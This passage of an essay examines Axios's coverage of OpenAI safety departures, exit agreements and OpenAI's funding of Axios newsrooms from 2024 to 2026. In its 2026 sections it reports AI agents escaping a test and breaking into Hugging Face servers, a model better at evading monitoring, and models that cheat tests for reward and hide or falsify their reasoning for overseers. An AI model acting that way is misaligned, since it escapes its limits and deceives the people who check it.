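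But the story was incomplete even on its own subject. Axios reported that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing resources and that Leike had complained of struggling for compute, but it omitted Fortune's report from the day before that the promise went unfulfilled. That was stronger evidence about the company's credibility than anything in the dispute over a voice. Axios instead described OpenAI's silence about its training data as the most important thing the company was equivocating about.

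Also on Wednesday 22 May, Vox published a second report, based on leaked documents, that cast doubt on Altman's apology. According to Gizmodo's summary, *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and a former head of personnel had signed documents containing the clawback provisions, and Lightcap had signed the restrictive agreement itself. Some departing employees had only a week to decide, although their original paperwork gave them 60 days. Business Insider noted that one document Altman signed was dated 10 April 2023, more than a year before he said he had not known about the provisions.

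Altman's signature meant that his denial needed checking, but it does not prove that he lied, because chief executives sign plenty of papers they have not read closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later declared in a filing in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov worked for a competitor by then, but he made the accusation in court under his own name.

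On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticism, but not those to whom the company had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused "great people who have worked hard for us".

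### The safety committee and the open letter

On 28 May, Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) reported that the company had announced a committee of directors and senior staff, including Altman, to advise the board on safety. A source "familiar with the company's thinking" told Axios that the co-founder John Schulman had become head of alignment science and would handle both near-term safety and the long-term work of the old Superalignment team. The source said OpenAI thought the new arrangement would be more effective and planned to invest more in it over time.

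Axios put all this under "Between the lines", after remarking that OpenAI was clearly trying to reassure the world. The news about Schulman was useful, but the promise of more investment was much less so, because it came from an anonymous source a week after Fortune reported that OpenAI had broken a public promise. Axios noted that several employees had complained about promised resources, but it did not challenge the source's new promise.

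Axios was harsher the next day, when *Sam Altman is starting to look a lot like Mark Zuckerberg* (2024) accused Altman of "dodging PR disasters and spewing apologies" and said that Silicon Valley rewards leaders who would rather ask forgiveness than permission.

On 4 June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported these demands clearly, and noted that the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had endorsed the letter.

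Axios added OpenAI's response after publication. The company said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, and it pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and new safety committee. Axios had reported a week earlier that Altman sat on that committee. This was worth repeating, since the committee might not reassure employees with a complaint about the chief executive.

Axios covered the exit agreements in one sentence, under "Catch up quick", writing that Altman had retreated from a threat to take back "stock option grants" if departing staff did not cooperate. Axios did not say that the employees had already earned this equity, or that cooperating meant never criticising the company. It also wrongly described the equity as stock options, as it had on 22 May. It did not name Vox here, and it did not mention the leaked documents here or on 22 May.

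Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the connection much more weight. It found the signers' public allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. But the agreements employees had signed were a possible reason they were saying so little. This made the contracts central to understanding the letter, while a reader of Axios would have taken them for another of OpenAI's recent controversies.

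Axios' way of covering these events can be defended. The whole 29 May issue of *AI+* (2024), its daily AI newsletter, ran to 994 words, which Axios estimated would take three and a half minutes to read. Few people would have read Vox on the contracts, Fortune on the chips and all of Leike's thread, and Axios' 22 May story put much of this in one place. Axios also reported the letter and the end of the team without exaggerating either.

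Axios had space to fill these gaps, however. Its 20 May story includes several paragraphs on the history of doomsday fears and on people who doubt that AGI is possible. Axios could have added a sentence there saying that contracts restrained former employees from speaking, and another on 22 May saying that OpenAI had reportedly never delivered the computing power. Both details would have helped readers decide whether to believe the company's replies, which Axios took care to include.

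### Whether dissent ended

The open letter appeared fifteen days after the "last gasp" prediction, and some of its signers still worked at OpenAI, so dissent had not ended with Sutskever and Leike. Former staff could also dissent more easily because OpenAI had released them from its ban on criticism. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had decided to leave before she heard that Sutskever and Leike had resigned, said publicly on 22 May that she shared their concerns and had others about accountability and transparency.

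The departures also continued. In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. This estimate came from a critic who had left the company in April, but Goldman also named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, so it did not rest on Kokotajlo's word alone. He described the exits as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He also said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI responded with almost the same statement about its safety record that it had given Axios in June.

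Schulman was among the eight. He left for Anthropic in August, about two months after Axios's source had named him as the person who would continue the Superalignment team's work. In October, OpenAI disbanded another group, the AGI Readiness team, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage left. NBC DFW reported that the company told CNBC it fully supported Brundage's decision to do independent research, so he appears to have left on good terms. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November, according to Obsolete. She and Schulman had both been on the safety committee that OpenAI set up in May.

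Axios was therefore wrong if it meant that the protests and resignations were nearly over. It may have meant that the dissenters had lost, which was closer to the truth, since Kokotajlo himself described the people who worried most about AGI as "increasingly marginalized" inside the company. But safety staff kept losing the argument and leaving over it, which looks more like the "larger divide" that Axios first mentioned and then played down.

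## OpenAI's payments to Axios and the coverage of 2025 and 2026

### The deal

On 15 January 2025, seven months after the open letter, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would help Axios open newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville under a three-year agreement. Axios chose the cities. OpenAI already had deals with nearly 20 media organisations, but it had never directly funded newsrooms before, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news business. In 2026 the two companies added nine more newsletters. OpenAI is paying the start-up costs of all thirteen, including staff and technology, and gives Axios employees its business tools free.

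In return, ChatGPT can answer users' questions with summaries and quotations from Axios stories, with credit and links. Axios reported this when it announced the deal, but did not mention that the deal also lets OpenAI train its models on Axios's free published articles, a term CJR reported in August 2026. OpenAI also has a practical interest in local reporting, because Americans send ChatGPT about a million prompts a week looking for local news, which reporters have to gather. VandeHei saw a further motive, telling CJR, "They need some wins."

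The companies will not disclose how much OpenAI is paying. VandeHei told Nieman Lab only that the figure was "significant". The companies also will not say whether Axios gave up the right to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* treats this as more important than the amount, since other newspapers are suing OpenAI for training on their work. If Axios did give up that right, part of the money is in effect payment for not suing.

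VandeHei said in January 2025 that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI", and that Axios planned to keep the four newsrooms open if the funding stopped. Axios probably depends on the money more now, because OpenAI funds three times as many newsletters as it did then and the local business as a whole is still unprofitable. Axios also laid off 10% of its staff in the months before the deal and cut another eleven jobs in 2026.

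### What Axios tells its readers

Issie Lapowsky, who investigated the deal for CJR, found that Axios does not disclose it in most of its coverage of OpenAI and generally mentions it only in stories about media deals. One staff member, who asked not to be named, told Lapowsky that the lack of transparency had contributed to some unease among reporters. Holly Moore, the executive editor of Axios Local, said that early doubts about letting OpenAI train on stories had eased once managers made clear that nobody had to use AI in reporting. Moore was addressing concerns about how reporters work, not whether readers are told about the payments.

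Axios has a standard notice about its relationship with OpenAI, which appears at the end of *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, a story about OpenAI's grants to another journalism organisation. In under 40 words, Axios states that OpenAI can "access part of Axios' story archives", helps to fund local launches and provides some AI tools. The notice ends, "Axios has editorial independence." The word "access" is a vague term for permission to train AI models, but readers can still learn from the notice that the two companies do business together.

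VandeHei told CJR that the contract is "silent" on the separation between the newsroom and the business side because both companies took Axios's independence for granted: "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write." A clause guaranteeing independence would have protected Axios if OpenAI openly demanded a change to a story, but it would have done less to reduce the risk that editors go easy on a company that pays for their colleagues' jobs.

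VandeHei has a serious case. The money pays for local newsletters, while the national technology desk does much of the reporting on OpenAI. Axios has repeatedly covered damaging allegations about ChatGPT's role in teenage suicides, and it followed OpenAI's court fight with Musk closely. Reporters in cities where OpenAI funds the newsletter have written about local fights over data centres. Axios has also always depended on advertising from large companies, so its reporters were already covering companies that paid it. CJR reported no case of Axios changing or dropping a story to please OpenAI.

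VandeHei's last argument is weaker. He said readers could decide for themselves whether the coverage was biased, and that "the market will set the relationship". Readers can only judge whether the deal biases the coverage if they know about it, and most of Axios's stories about OpenAI do not mention it.

CJR also reported that VandeHei began talking to several leading AI companies and their leaders, including Altman, in late 2023. Axios was covering Altman's firing that November, and VandeHei co-wrote a column about it. This timing does not show that the talks influenced the coverage. CJR does not say whether they started before or after the firing, and describes them as conversations about how AI might affect the media. VandeHei told Nieman Lab that the deal took about six months to work out, which suggests that serious negotiation began in mid-2024. By then Axios had already published its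 story comparing Altman to Mark Zuckerberg, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to win his favor.

### Other outlets with OpenAI deals

Several outlets whose reporting on OpenAI was stronger than Axios's also have agreements with the company. OpenAI's January 2025 announcement named The Atlantic and Vox Media, whose site Vox had exposed the exit agreements. Both publishers let ChatGPT's search show summaries and excerpts of their articles with links. Vox Media uses OpenAI's technology to recommend gifts and to match advertisers with editorial projects. The Atlantic uses it for experiments, including a chatbot that can search the magazine's archive, on a site separate from its journalism.

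These arrangements could create conflicts of interest too. Axios's potential conflict is more direct because OpenAI pays to start Axios newsrooms, so some Axios reporters owe their jobs to the deal. Most of those reporters don't cover OpenAI, though.

A business deal with OpenAI does not prevent tough reporting on the company. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, is also an OpenAI partner, and its chief executive publicly praised "Sam Altman and his trusty team". The Journal was still the first to report that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in October 2026.

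### Safety stories in 2026

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) covered a wave of warnings from people in the industry. It cited Platformer's report that OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure AGI benefits everyone. Axios added that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

Axios was less careful in August. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the head of safety and the "chief futurist" among several departing executives, then quoted an unnamed source who called the departures "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Readers could not tell whether this source had helped push the executives out.

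The Next Web reported what appears to be the same departure of the safety head, and presented it as the latest in two years of safety departures and disbanded teams. It identified the chief futurist as Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team before OpenAI disbanded it. Two of the people on Axios's list had therefore held senior jobs in safety or alignment, and an anonymous remark about performance was a weak explanation for why they left.

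By then OpenAI's safety problems were major news. In July a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later told Axios, before other outlets, that it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Altman also gave Axios an interview shortly before Astra came out. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* consists almost entirely of his own words. It describes the Hugging Face breach as "shocking", but includes no outside critic to answer his claim that AI had "gone better than people thought it was going to go". Exclusives and interviews like these could affect coverage as much as the money does, because reporters want the next one. That pressure applies equally to outlets with no OpenAI deal.

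Axios gave critics more space after Astra's release. Its article *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported that the model was better at avoiding monitoring. It quoted Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, as saying that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". The article also included OpenAI's response that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company had not intended this.

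Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* was harsher. It quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." It also quoted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who accused tech companies of calling for safety in public while paying lobbyists to fight it. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

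*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), a separate Axios story, focused on Coxon and two other Anthropic researchers. In the story about the race, the only named researchers below executive level who criticised their employers' conduct or plans were from Anthropic. The people quoted from OpenAI held senior posts, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Anthropic researchers had just spoken out under their own names, so this difference isn't necessarily a sign of favouritism. Pachocki also raised concerns, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

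Neither the interview nor the stories about monitoring and the race include a notice of the OpenAI deal in their text. This is consistent with CJR's broader finding but is weaker evidence, because archived web pages sometimes lose notices that readers saw.

### The report on unreleased models

Axios published its most substantial report on safety dissent, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), on 24 November 2026. It drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

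Mills explained the technical worries well. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers used to monitor models by reading their step-by-step reasoning. According to the sources, the most advanced models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it.

Several employees also told Mills that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied at greater length, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

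This was far better sourced than Axios's November 2023 report on the old board's thinking, which relied on one person. But Mills did not say how many sources worked at each company, and some who described the debates worked at neither, so readers cannot tell how many employees "many" means. One version of the headline also exaggerated by calling the models "too powerful to ever release", when some of the insiders thought the problem could be solved.

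### The October firings

Axios's newsletter *AI+* covered the firings on 2 October, the day after they happened. In the lead item of *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), Maria Curi argued that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence over OpenAI and its rivals. Under "Yes, but", Curi wrote that OpenAI had shown limits to the dissent it would tolerate, "firing three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information".

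Curi was sensible to write "allegedly" and right that the firings might be about dissent. But the sentence left out the names of the three people fired and the fact that they worked on safety, and it gave only the company's reason for firing them.

A week later the Associated Press had much more information, because the researchers had published a letter. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

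OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan pointed out that the company had not given more specific reasons. Axios had failed to flag a similar gap in Altman and Brockman's statement in May 2024. Forlini (2026) put the connection to the Hugging Face investigation in the headline of a Fortune story, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

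The Associated Press is also an OpenAI partner and uses the company's technology to produce news. The copy of Chan's story on Netscape's news site doesn't disclose this, though sites that reprint wire stories may drop such notices. Comparing the full article with Axios's one sentence shows how much the sentence left out for anyone who read nothing else. It would be unfair to judge Axios by that comparison, because the sentence was written the day after the firings and the article was written after the researchers had replied.

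### How the treatment of dissent changed

In May 2024 Axios had suggested that the departures from OpenAI might be "the last gasp of dissent". Curi concluded nearly the opposite, that some researchers were "nearly as influential" as Altman or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in setting the terms of the safety debate. As evidence, Curi reported that Brockman had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers criticised. OpenAI had also recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

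Curi may have overstated the researchers' power, since OpenAI had just fired three of its safety researchers. According to the same item, executives were also responding to public hostility and a series of safety incidents, either of which could explain the change in OpenAI's politics.

More significantly, Axios now treats safety researchers as informed witnesses. In November it reported extensively to find out what they thought, whereas in 2024 it relied mostly on their public posts. The contrast is only partial, because Axios also reported the June 2024 open letter fairly. Still, criticism of OpenAI became more prominent after the company started paying Axios, which is evidence against the crudest suspicion, that OpenAI bought Axios's silence.

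The nine stories from 2026 are much weaker evidence against a subtler effect. They were chosen because they deal with safety or with people leaving, so they probably make Axios look more interested in dissent than its coverage as a whole would. They cannot show whether Axios left other stories unwritten. By 2026, even an outlet that wanted to please OpenAI could hardly have ignored safety, because of the Hugging Face break-in and warnings from the company's own chief scientist about the pace of development.

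A proper test would compare all of Axios's OpenAI stories from before and after January 2025 with those of an outlet that takes no money from the company. Using The New York Times for comparison would introduce a different conflict of interest, because it has been suing OpenAI since 2023.
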